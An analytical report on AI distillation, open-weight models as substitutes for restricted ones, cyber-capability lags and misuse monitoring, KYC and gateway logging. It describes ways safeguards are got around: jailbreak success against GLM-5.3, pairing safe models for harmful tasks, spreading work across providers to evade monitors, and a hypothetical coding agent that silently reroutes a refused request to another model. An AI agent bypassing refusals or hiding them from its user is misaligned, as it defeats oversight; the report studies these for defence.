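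The lag doesn't settle the argument, because a lab that mainly copies will stay some months behind the lab it copies, but so will an inventive lab with fewer chips. Anthropic's claim is more modest than the official's. It says the Chinese labs' progress depends "in significant part" on American capabilities, and that distilling at scale also takes advanced chips.

Distillation probably saved several of these labs time and money, especially on coding and agents, which most of the allegations concern, but the evidence doesn't show that it was the main reason for their progress. The evidence that MiniMax copied Claude on a large scale is fairly strong. The evidence that answers from American models produced DeepSeek's original breakthrough is much weaker. If American developers stopped distillation entirely, Chinese labs would likely fall further behind, but they would still have their engineers,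 chips and existing models.

### Whether safeguards survive copying

Anthropic has not published a test of its claim that copies are unlikely to keep the original model's safeguards. Whether they do depends on the safeguard. Misuse filters and account checks are separate from the model, so a copy can't learn them from the model's answers, and the copy's developer would have to build new ones.

Refusals are different because they appear in a model's answers, so a student can learn to refuse dangerous requests if its training examples include refusals. A lab collecting working computer code has little reason to ask for refusals and may discard any it gets. Further training on harmless material can also weaken refusals that the student learned earlier. But a lab can add safety training after distillation, so a copy need not be unrestricted. DeepSeek allegedly used Claude to write politically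 acceptable answers to sensitive questions, which suggests that it was adding its own political restrictions, though not the safety restrictions that Anthropic cares about.

The teacher model's safeguards also limit what a distiller can collect. Suppose a lab wants to copy a frontier model's skill at the security work that Ostrel, the hypothetical payments company, needs done on its card terminal. The teacher may explain how to find and repair flaws but refuse to show how to exploit them, so the lab's training examples would cover only finding and repairing. This may offer little protection in programming, because a student model that understands flaws well may work out the attack by itself. It should offer more protection against biological weapons, because ordinary coding answers teach a student little of what it would need to know about them.

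Copying ordinary skills can also serve purposes that the developer's rules forbid. Anthropic fears that foreign labs will pass copied capabilities to military and intelligence services, and the Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (2026) describes Chinese research on military applications of distillation. A military user that wants to analyze documents faster, for example, can use a copy that doesn't answer questions about weapons.

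Researchers could test whether safeguards survive distillation by giving the same dangerous requests to the teacher, and to the student before and after it. They would have to measure how useful the answers were as well as how often each model refused, since a weak student that readily gives wrong instructions may be less dangerous than a strong one that usually refuses.

### Federal guidance on distillation

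Existing US export controls are poorly suited to distillation. Kevin Wolf, a former Commerce Department official, told Fortune, "Querying it through an API is not exporting the model." The June 2026 order did restrict access to running models, but it applied to all foreign nationals, whether or not they were trying to copy a model.

In October 2026 Representatives Harrigan, a Republican, and George Whitesides, a Democrat, proposed a milder approach. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, reported that their AI Cyber Defense Act would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to develop voluntary standards for preventing distillation by organisations headquartered in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or directed by companies based there. Harrigan fears that foreign rivals will let American companies pay for the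 research, copy the results for 5 to 10% of the cost and then overtake them when the American market falters.

Voluntary standards could help smaller developers, who may not have Anthropic's detection tools, but they would not penalise the labs that copy models. A separate House bill, which the Foreign Affairs Committee approved unanimously in April, would require a public list of the companies responsible and authorise sanctions against them. Sanctions would make getting caught more damaging, but they could also create problems for American firms that have built products on Chinese open-weight models. The maker of the coding tool Cursor, for example, acknowledged basing a product on one of Moonshot's models.

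NIST would first have to define a distillation attack. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that many labs train on other models' outputs with permission, and that American developers who object to copying face lawsuits over copyrighted work they used for training. A definition based on volume would catch large legitimate customers and miss projects that need only 5,000 answers. One based on fraudulent accounts would be easier to apply, but it would miss a company that buys access openly and then trains on the answers against the seller's terms. ByteDance, for instance, buys access to OpenAI's models from Microsoft in its own name. If it trained a competing model on the answers, OpenAI could object to that use, but ByteDance would not have used a fraudulent account.

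## Open-weight models as substitutes

Replacing a restricted model with an open-weight one doesn't require deception. If a developer refuses to serve Ostrel, the hypothetical payments company, Ostrel can download another company's open-weight model and run it on its own computers, or rent that model from a hosting company with looser terms. Ostrel doesn't need a foreign subsidiary or a borrowed account, and it breaks no promise to the developer.

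A developer that runs its own model can watch for misuse, suspend customers, improve its filters and withdraw the model. Publishing the weights permanently removes these options, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an analysis by the British government's AI Security Institute. Deleting the original download doesn't delete the copies, and a safety update reaches only the users who choose to install it. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* notes that organisations running a model themselves are responsible for its access controls, logging and monitoring. A bank might manage these safeguards well, but a criminal has no reason to use them.

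A company that hosts an open-weight model can still see requests and turn customers away, but those customers can use the same model through another host or run it themselves.

### How long a restriction lasts

Once an equally capable open-weight model exists, restricting the closed model no longer keeps the capability from anyone able to run the open one. If open models trail closed ones by L months on some task, restricting a new closed model from launch denies outsiders that capability for about L months. Restricting it s months after launch denies them the capability for about L − s months. People who find a relay or a stolen account may get access sooner.

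The latest estimate of L for hacking is six to seven months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, published it in October 2026 in *Open-weight models*, a collection of its findings. The estimate is based on GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu.

Researchers measure how far open models lag behind closed ones by giving both the same tests. They find the earliest closed model that scored at least as high as a given open model, then count the months between the two release dates. yaroslavvb (2026) uses this definition in *How far behind is open-source AI?* and warns that it doesn't measure the distance to the best closed model. In June, for example, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched a closed model only 3.4 months older, while Claude Fable 5 was well ahead of both.

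Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's general index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, scored 153.5, so Kimi K2.6 trailed closed models by at least five months.

A small change in a model's score can greatly change its estimated lag. OpenAI's GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, scored 150.0. If Kimi K2.6's true score were two points lower, which is within Epoch's range of uncertainty, GPT-5 would have matched it and the lag would be more than eight months. An average over several models is more reliable, and Epoch put the average general lag at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026.

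For example, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted model, on 7 April 2026. With a lag of six to seven months, an open-weight model would have matched it between 7 October and 7 November.

It may have arrived sooner. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). That puts their release around 28 August, less than five months after Anthropic's announcement. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an analysis for Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits (working attacks on software flaws) without human help, as Mythos Preview could.

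Epoch's longer estimate, six to seven months, compares overall scores on hacking tests. If Epoch counted back from GLM-5.3's release, GLM-5.3 roughly matches the closed models of January or February 2026, which were weaker than Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 may therefore be able to do the same kind of work as Mythos Preview, but less reliably. A government that fears any automated exploit should plan around the shorter estimate.

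Anthropic launched the stronger Mythos 5 in early June. If the lag is again six to seven months, an open-weight model would match it at hacking between early December 2026 and early January 2027. This projection is based on a recent lag, and one unusually good or disappointing release could make it wrong.

### Why a general lag can mislead

Open-weight models can lag behind closed models by less on a dangerous task than they do overall. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June. Its overall capabilities were similar to those of a closed model from December 2025, six months earlier, but its hacking capabilities were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, four months earlier. Anyone who planned around the six-month lag would have overestimated by two months how long open-weight models would take to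 match Opus 4.6 at hacking.

Epoch estimates a longer lag for hacking (six to seven months) than for general capabilities (four months), the opposite of CAISI's pattern. The two sets of estimates cover different models and periods, so they don't contradict each other, but they suggest there is no fixed way to convert one lag into the other.

Developers can train models to do well on public tests, so published scores may make open models look closer to the frontier than they are. *How far behind are open models* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by roughly four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. But a lab that concentrates on one skill, such as finding software flaws, can catch up on that skill much faster than it does overall.

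An average score can also hide whether a model completes the dangerous step, because exploit tests often give credit for partial progress. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 41 flaws in part of the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, but it never reached the final stage, at which an attacker can run their own code on the target. The best closed models reached that stage on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

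The same institutes had Kimi K3 attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It reached step 17 on average, while the best American models averaged 28.5, but it completed the attack in one of its ten attempts. An attacker who can try repeatedly needs only one success, so the average understates the danger. But the simulation had no active defenders, and on a real network the failed attempts might raise an alarm.

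None of these figures gives a lag for biological weapons. UK AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its hacking tests.

### What evaluators found

In 2025, UK AISI found in internal tests that open-weight models released between January and September were six to ten months behind the best closed models at hacking. By July 2026, the gap had narrowed to four to seven months. The institute used 70 short security tasks, ranging in difficulty from technically trained beginner to expert. It also used the simulated company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours to attack.

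| Open-weight model | Test | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Simulated network | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

UK AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer network simulations than short tasks. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it did not tune its setup to maximize their performance.

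The open models were cheaper too. At advertised prices, a full attempt on a network cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one Opus attempt, someone could make about 70 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which partly compensates for its lower success rate.

Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3's ability to develop exploits was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The security research firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was Irregular's best result for an openly available model, though still behind the leading models.

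Refusals did little to limit any of these models. UK AISI found that safeguards barely affected its tests, and both GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 helped develop exploits in CAISI's tests. GLM-5.2 also blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models CAISI compared it with. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, depending on the technique, while the same techniques failed against Claude with its safeguards on. Anthropic benefits commercially from that comparison, but two government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, found similar weaknesses in earlier Chinese models.

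CAISI found that GLM-5.2 might resist jailbreaks better than other Chinese open-weight models. This helps when a host runs the model with its safeguards in place, but it offers little protection against people who download the weights and run the model themselves, because they can remove the safeguards. Refusal rates therefore predict what a casual user will experience better than what a determined attacker can do.

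### Marginal risk

A model's marginal risk is the harm people could do with it beyond what they could already do without it. If an equally capable model is free to download, restricting another adds little protection and still burdens legitimate users. On this view, rejecting Ostrel's application protects nobody if GLM-5.3 can examine the card terminal just as well as the restricted model.

Some capabilities were available elsewhere even before GLM-5.3. In June, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that researchers could already find, without using advanced models like Mythos, many of the flaws those models were finding. The security firm Aisle claimed that its AI agents outperformed Mythos in several tests, although Aisle has a product to sell.

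The argument is sound when the open model is as capable as the restricted one, but the best closed models have so far stayed ahead. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking at its release, but that it was significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Baptista and Chen, journalists who covered the launch of GLM-5.3, reported that Mythos 5 still beat it on exploit tests. Restricting the newest model therefore still keeps some capabilities from attackers, but this is probably no longer true once open models have overtaken it. Developers should loosen such limits as the substitutes improve.

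Assessing marginal risk one release at a time can also be misleading. Each developer can correctly say that its model adds only a little risk compared with the previous open model, but after ten such releases the total increase may be large.

An open-weight model can also be harder to use than a closed one. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, which at one byte each would need 320 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary laptop has. An organised group can rent the hardware, but someone acting on impulse may give up.

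Ready-made software makes this obstacle smaller. In late September and early October 2026, attackers breached several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), they used an open-source security-testing tool powered by a DeepSeek model. If those reports are right, the attackers didn't have to build an AI hacking system from scratch. The reports don't establish whether they downloaded the model or reached it through a host, or whether a closed model would have refused to help.

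Even a temporary lead gives defenders valuable time to prepare. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for sharing Mythos Preview with selected defenders, had less than five months before attackers could download a model like GLM-5.3. In that time, participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

But finding a flaw protects users only after someone writes a fix and the users install it. In April, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) predicted that attackers would increasingly exploit known flaws that organisations had not yet fixed. In Epoch's October tests, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working exploits before the fixes had reached users, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release.

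### The case for openness

Many of the people who defend software will never be on a closed developer's list of approved users. Project Glasswing included large companies such as Apple, but volunteers maintain much of the software that other programs depend on. Baptista and Chen report that when Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, it argued that open-source developers and smaller security teams should also have advanced defensive tools. These defenders can use an open-weight model without applying for access or passing a government ID check, including in countries where American developers don't sell.

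Open weights also let defenders work on material they can't send to an outside company, such as private source code and reports of unpatched flaws. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more.

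Users of open-weight models also depend less on their supplier. A hospital or a small country can keep running a model after its developer goes bankrupt, raises prices or changes its policy. In June 2026, customers lost access to Claude Fable 5 because of a government order unrelated to their conduct. Researchers can examine and modify an open model directly, and UK AISI says some of its safety research requires access to weights. Openness also prevents a few companies and the governments that regulate them from deciding who may use an important technology.

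Open models may reduce the harm from relay services. A student in a barred region who downloads a good model has less reason to send private work through a stranger's server or to pay for a stolen account.

Critics reply that attackers adapt faster than defenders. The Next Web quotes one, Papadatos, as saying that a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. A developer also cannot undo a mistaken release, but it can still release a model it has held back too long. This is a strong reason for caution when a model is the first to make a serious attack much easier, but a weak reason to withhold an ordinary coding or translation model, or one whose dangerous abilities are already widely available.

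As a compromise, Z.ai let vetted security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 for two weeks before it released the weights, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes. A delay of several months would give defenders more time and still leave the model open afterwards. But Z.ai would lose sales and attention while competitors caught up, so a voluntary delay of that length seems unlikely. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing cyber risks reportedly doesn't cover open-source models.

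### What the House committee chairs found

Many companies use Chinese open-weight models even though American developers would gladly have them as customers. On 20 November 2026, the chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published the results of a seven-month investigation into why. They found that both startups and large companies choose Chinese models because the models are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as leading American systems.

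The chairs examined three companies. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) gives these details from their report:

| Company | Reported use |
|---|---|
| Airbnb | Customised Qwen models, running in the United States, help with about 80,000 customer interactions a day and summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls |
| Anysphere, maker of Cursor | Built its main coding model, Composer 2, on a Moonshot model |
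| DoorDash | Authorised and deployed 25 Chinese model families, spending at least $5,000 on each |

In the part of the report that Bot Mutiny reviewed, the chairs did not accuse any of the three companies of breaking the law. Airbnb and DoorDash had no commercial deals with the Chinese developers whose models they used and had paid them nothing. Such use is hard to track because a download leaves no contract or invoice. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads over the previous year on the leading site for open models, but download counts don't measure how many of those models ended up in products.

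Composer 2, a popular American product, was built on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, but the public learned this only after an independent developer identified the model. If the origin of a popular product can go unnoticed, an AI developer is unlikely to find out which model a customer it rejected runs in private.

The chairs compare the trend to the spread of equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which Congress later paid to remove from American networks. They worry that some Chinese models produce less secure code when a prompt mentions politically sensitive topics, that new licences require some large users to negotiate separate terms, and that Chinese models will become hard to replace. DoorDash said it could take up to six months to replace a model embedded in a larger system, but that it could switch models almost immediately for most other uses.

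The report makes 12 recommendations. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists the main ones, including an American open-weight initiative, a standard for recording where models come from, and an AI "bill of materials" that lists a product's components. The chairs also want the government to evaluate Chinese models systematically and to bar them from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. According to Bot Mutiny, the federal ban would include a narrow waiver process.

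Records of a model's origin would help companies that want to know what they are running. Neither these records nor a procurement ban would stop a foreign intelligence service or a criminal from downloading the same weights. These measures are better suited to reducing American dependence on Chinese suppliers than to denying anyone a capability.

An American alternative to Chinese open-weight models has support outside Congress. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the government to make safer open-weight models a national priority, and the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a legal safe harbour for them. If American open models came close to the frontier, companies like Airbnb could switch to them. But people whom Anthropic or OpenAI had refused could download them too, and the lag between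 closed and open models, which gives the two developers' restrictions their value, could shrink.

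## Combinations of models and agents that call other models

An open-weight model too weak to replace a restricted one can still be used alongside it. Agents already combine models for ordinary reasons. A programming agent might use an expensive model to plan a change and a cheap one to write the tests. Such combinations can weaken use restrictions, because each developer controls only its own model and sees only the requests sent to that model.

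### Why safe models can make an unsafe system

Someone who can use both a capable model that refuses dangerous requests and a weak model that can't fulfil them may be able to do harm by combining them, even if a developer would consider each model safe on its own. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) found that a pair of models succeeded at a harmful programming task 43% of the time, although neither exceeded about 3% alone. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) found that safeguarded models could help a weaker model answer dangerous questions that the safeguarded models mostly refused when asked directly.

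The 2024 study's lesson for safety testing still applies, although the models it used are long obsolete. A developer tests a model before release, but if a competitor publishes a better open-weight model six months later, the old results may no longer hold, even though the tested model hasn't changed. Jones and colleagues therefore recommended testing combinations for as long as a model is in use. A developer can't test every combination, but it could pair its own model with the best open-weight model and repeat the test when a better one appears.

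Stricter refusals would do little to solve this problem. OpenAI describes a "gray zone" of requests that may be innocent or part of something harmful, such as translating a text, modifying code or creating a website. A model that refused all such requests would be useless to most of its customers.

### What each developer saw

OpenAI has found several groups that used ChatGPT for part of a job and apparently planned to use another company's model for the rest. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a Russian influence campaign, Stop News, whose operators had ChatGPT write video scripts and prompts for a video model. OpenAI found finished videos on YouTube and TikTok but couldn't confirm which company's model had made them. That company may have seen only requests for short news clips. OpenAI also banned Chinese-language accounts that had used ChatGPT for phishing and researched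 how to automate more of the work with DeepSeek, though it couldn't confirm whether they went ahead.

According to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025), the groups OpenAI found typically planned with ChatGPT and used other models to carry out the plan. This pattern may partly reflect what OpenAI can detect. A plan for a phishing campaign is easier to recognise than one harmless-looking piece of it, so OpenAI was less likely to find people who planned elsewhere and used ChatGPT for only a piece.

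In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan an online campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister that month. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). OpenAI didn't see the work done in between. The user's other reports mentioned DeepSeek and Qwen models running on the operators' own computers, but OpenAI couldn't verify this.

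OpenAI found the campaign's hashtag on several websites, in posts that almost nobody read. ChatGPT's refusal apparently hadn't stopped the campaign. OpenAI learned this only because the user returned to ChatGPT to write a status report, which a more careful user would have written with another model.

Google's view has been just as partial. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds* reports that TEMP.Hex, a Chinese hacking group, used Gemini and other AI tools to compile information about individuals, including people in Pakistan. Google didn't see TEMP.Hex act directly on that research, but the group soon included similar targets in a campaign. In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group described UNC5673, which has notable overlaps with TEMP.Hex and pooled accounts for Gemini, Claude and OpenAI's models. Google could examine the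 Gemini accounts, but it would have needed help from Anthropic and OpenAI to see the rest.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking criminal group that broke into an AI vendor's testing system and stole the vendor's API keys for several developers' models. The group then attacked about thirty AI companies in four days. A developer whose key is stolen this way sees unusual activity from a known customer, but may not know that the thief also holds the customer's keys for other developers' models.

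These reports are poor evidence of how common such combinations are. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* notes that Anthropic sees only misuse of its own models and that sophisticated attackers may choose other providers or open models to avoid its monitoring.

### Whose customer an agent is

An agent can't sign a contract, so the customer is whoever holds the account it uses. If a company gives an agent the company's own keys for models from two developers, the company is a customer of both, and each developer's terms cover the requests sent to that developer. If the agent's maker or a gateway supplies the keys, that business is the developers' customer, and the company may have a contract only with that business.

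The first developer's terms may still apply after the work moves to another model. OpenAI, for example, prohibits using its models' output for fraud. A scammer who gets a harmless paragraph from ChatGPT and has another model work it into a fraudulent message still breaks OpenAI's terms, though OpenAI is unlikely to find out.

People can also use a model without knowing whose it is. For example, Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded users' requests to Claude. According to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), the two companies also allegedly used Claude's answers as training data. If Anthropic is right, someone typing into Moonshot's Kimi chatbot could have been using Claude without seeing Anthropic's terms. Many legitimate products also call another company's model, but with the developer's permission.

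A gateway that charges by use has to record which customer sent each request, when, to which model, and how many tokens it used. Billing doesn't require it to keep prompts or answers, and customers with confidential data may insist that it not keep them. If an agent tries two models through the same gateway, the gateway's logs can show both attempts, but if the agent sends its requests directly to the developers, perhaps only its own logs connect them.

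### When software sends a refused request elsewhere

Veldane, a hypothetical hospital software company, uses a coding agent made by another firm. Someone reports a flaw in Veldane's login page, and an engineer asks the agent to confirm it. The first model refuses because the request resembles preparation for an attack. The agent treats the refusal as a failed request and, by default, sends the request through a gateway to a second model. The agent's maker designed this feature for outages. The second model confirms the flaw and Veldane fixes it, but the engineer never learns of the refusal.

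Veldane is allowed to test its own software, and if the second provider permits such work, probably nobody has broken a rule. But no person decided that the refusal was mistaken, and the agent would have done the same for an intruder using the engineer's computer.

| Party | What it knew | What it should be responsible for |
|---|---|---|
| Veldane | It owned the login page | Authorising the test and choosing which models may receive its code |
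| First developer | The request, the account and the refusal | Marking the refusal so that software can distinguish it from an outage |
| Agent's maker | Its software retried every failure | The default setting, and telling customers about it |
| Gateway | Which customer called the second model | Sending the request to the model the agent chose and recording which one answered |
| Second provider | One new request, with no history | Applying its own rules to that request |

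The agent's maker bears most of the responsibility for the switch because it chose the default. A better default would retry automatically after an outage but stop and ask a person after a refusal. Anthropic's API already marks some refusals with their own code, so software can distinguish those from outages. Because models often refuse legitimate security work, engineers would soon tire of approving every retry. Veldane could instead approve a second model in advance for testing its own products, and would then be responsible for that choice.

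The agent could also tell the second provider that another model had refused. This would give the provider a reason to look more closely at the request, but if it refused automatically, one developer's overcautious filter would also block requests from its competitors' customers.

### Monitoring whole accounts and groups of accounts

A developer can at least link the parts of a task that reach its own model. *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored spying operation that Anthropic detected in September 2025. The individual tasks looked like harmless defensive work, but Anthropic recognised the operation by combining evidence from separate sessions. It couldn't have done this if the attackers had spread the sessions across several companies' models.

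Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues tested how much an account's history helps detect misuse. They measured detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen harmful case a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5. A standard filter that read one prompt at a time scored 0.60, and training it on examples of the same kind of misuse raised its score to 0.76.

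The researchers then kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts and had a model judge them together. With the small trained filter as the judge, the AUC rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. With a larger model it rose from 0.71 to 0.86, so the history helped much more when the judge could reason about it. False alarms remained a problem when most of a user's requests were harmless. The method also requires the developer to trace every request to one user, which a relay service or a stolen key can prevent.

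Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) removed that assumption in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*. Their monitor scores each request for suspicion and groups it with similar requests from any account. When a group looks suspicious enough, a language model reads its most worrying requests together. The monitor added hardly any delay for about 99% of traffic compared with an ordinary monitor, and it caught attacks about 30% earlier.

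With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, it caught 65.8% of attack campaigns while wrongly refusing something in 1.47% of harmless conversations. An ordinary monitor caught 55% at the same false alarm rate. The researchers counted a campaign as caught if the monitor blocked even one harmful request, so some of the caught campaigns might have continued. A developer with 10 million harmless conversations a day would wrongly interrupt 147,000 of them. With that many false alarms, the developer should review an alert further before closing an account.

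The advantage narrowed as harmless traffic grew, and real traffic contains far more than 100 harmless conversations for each attack. The researchers concluded that the monitor helps but "does not solve" the problem. When six people spent two months trying to defeat the monitor, it unexpectedly also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because people reused variations of the same jailbreak across accounts.

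Developers may also struggle to predict their false-alarm rate. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026), a study of distillation detection, advises providers to expect about twice the false-alarm rate they set. Ordinary customers' requests can resemble one another too, and in one public log a measure of that similarity was twice as high in one period as in another. A threshold that works in one period may therefore flag many innocent customers in another.

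### Sharing signs of abuse between developers

A company that monitors its own traffic can't see what a user did with another company's model, so developers have begun to share some of what they find. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced that its members had agreed to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. OpenAI and Anthropic also say they have passed details of particular operations to industry partners.

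Public reports can also help. In 2025, Anthropic published a detailed report exposing an influence operation. OpenAI credited the report with helping it recognise the actor as one whose earlier operation it had disrupted the previous year. But a report published months after an operation can't stop it, and the operators may learn from it what gave them away.

Sharing information would be particularly useful when keys are stolen. If Anthropic discovers that a thief has taken a vendor's keys for several models, it can warn the vendor and the other developers the same day. They can revoke the keys without seeing anyone's prompts.

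The antitrust doubts that have limited sharing about distillation apply here too. Agreeing on whom to ban would be riskier than sharing facts, because it could look like a collective boycott, so each developer should decide for itself. A 2015 US law protects companies from antitrust claims when they share technical signs of cyberattacks, but because it covers cybersecurity, it would be little help with a smear campaign. The law was also written to expire in September 2025, and Congress then passed temporary extensions, so it is an uncertain basis for a permanent system.

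Privacy law also limits what developers can share, because prompts can contain medical details, trade secrets and information about people who never used the service. In the European Union, a developer needs a legal basis to share personal data and should share no more than the purpose requires. Hashing an email address, which replaces it with a code computed from it, makes it safer to compare, but the result can still count as personal data. A mistaken warning could also cause an innocent customer to lose access to several models at once, so developers should record where each warning came from, let it expire and correct it if the customer wins an appeal.

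### Agent identifiers and gateway logs

An agent identifier is a label on an agent's requests that links them to whoever is responsible for the agent. OpenAI and Anthropic already let API customers attach a coded identifier for each end user, so that the model developer can tell one abusive user from the rest of an application's traffic. But each customer chooses its own codes, so the same agent may have unrelated identifiers at two companies.

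A shared identifier could name the agent's operator and give each task a temporary number. In Veldane's case, both providers would record the same task number, so an investigator could match the two requests. A permanent number for each person would make matching easier, but it would also let companies track someone's activity across much of the AI market. Temporary numbers are better, with the operator keeping the record of who started each task.

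The operator would also have to sign the identifier cryptographically, or anyone could copy another company's. Even then, a criminal could leave it out. Developers could require identifiers for sensitive capabilities, but requiring them for every request would burden hobbyists and small businesses and would not affect models that criminals run themselves. Identifiers are therefore most useful for working out responsibility among companies that cooperate.

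Commercial gateways are a more practical place to impose a legal duty. The law could require them to record the customer, the time, the model requested, the model that answered and any switch after a refusal. At 500 bytes each, records of 100 million requests would take up only 50 gigabytes a day. The law shouldn't require gateways to store every prompt, which would be far more intrusive and give thieves more to steal. In March 2026 criminals claimed to have compromised a widely used gateway program, and Google Threat Intelligence Group warned that the attack could have exposed many customers' API keys.

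Such a duty wouldn't reach relay services that already ignore the law, or a person running gateway software at home. Developers can still look for those services in their own network data, as Google recommends. A lawful gateway's records would show which customer sent a request and which model answered it, but without the prompts they might not show whether the work was harmful. An investigator would have to ask the developers or the customer for the text, if any of them had kept it.

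## Know-your-customer checks on access to models

An investigator can use a gateway's log or an agent's identifier to find an account, but that helps only if someone checked who opened it. Banks have had to make such checks for decades. A know-your-customer (KYC) check establishes who a customer is, who owns it if it is a company, and whether its conduct matches the information it gave. AI developers have copied parts of this procedure since 2025, mostly for their more sensitive models and features.

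### The steps of a full check

Suppose a software firm in Singapore applies to use a frontier model for security testing. The firm belongs to Ostrel, the hypothetical payments company whose home region the developer doesn't serve. The developer first identifies the applicant by taking the firm's legal name, address and registration number, and the name of the employee who is applying. It then verifies those details by looking the firm up in the company register, comparing the employee's passport with a live photograph, and confirming that the employee may act for the firm. All these details are genuine, so the firm passes.

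The developer discovers Ostrel only by looking for the beneficial owner, the person or company that ultimately owns or controls the customer. Even then, the register may list only a holding company in a third country. US banks generally have to identify each person who owns at least 25% of a business customer, and one person who controls it, but they can usually rely on what the customer tells them.

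The developer also records what the firm wants the model for. The stated purpose needs to be specific enough to compare with the account's traffic, such as "ten engineers will test our own card terminals", because almost any hacking request would fit "security research". If the account with that stated purpose sends requests around the clock about web shops and chemistry homework, the firm is probably reselling access.

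When a customer's conduct doesn't match its stated purpose, the developer can ask for an explanation, withdraw the sensitive capability, suspend the account or report the customer to the authorities. A US bank that suspects money laundering must file a report with the Treasury and must not tell the customer. AI developers have no comparable general duty, so they largely decide what to report.

### What developers check now

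Anthropic began asking some users for identity documents in April 2026. An individual needs a physical government ID and may have to take a live selfie, according to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* noted that the company applied the check to "a few use cases" without saying which.

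OpenAI started a year earlier with a looser rule. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) reported that each ID could verify one organisation every 90 days, so one cooperative person could have verified about four a year. Under OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, a person can now verify only one account or organisation. OpenAI may also compare a business's details with official registration or tax records and screen it for risk.

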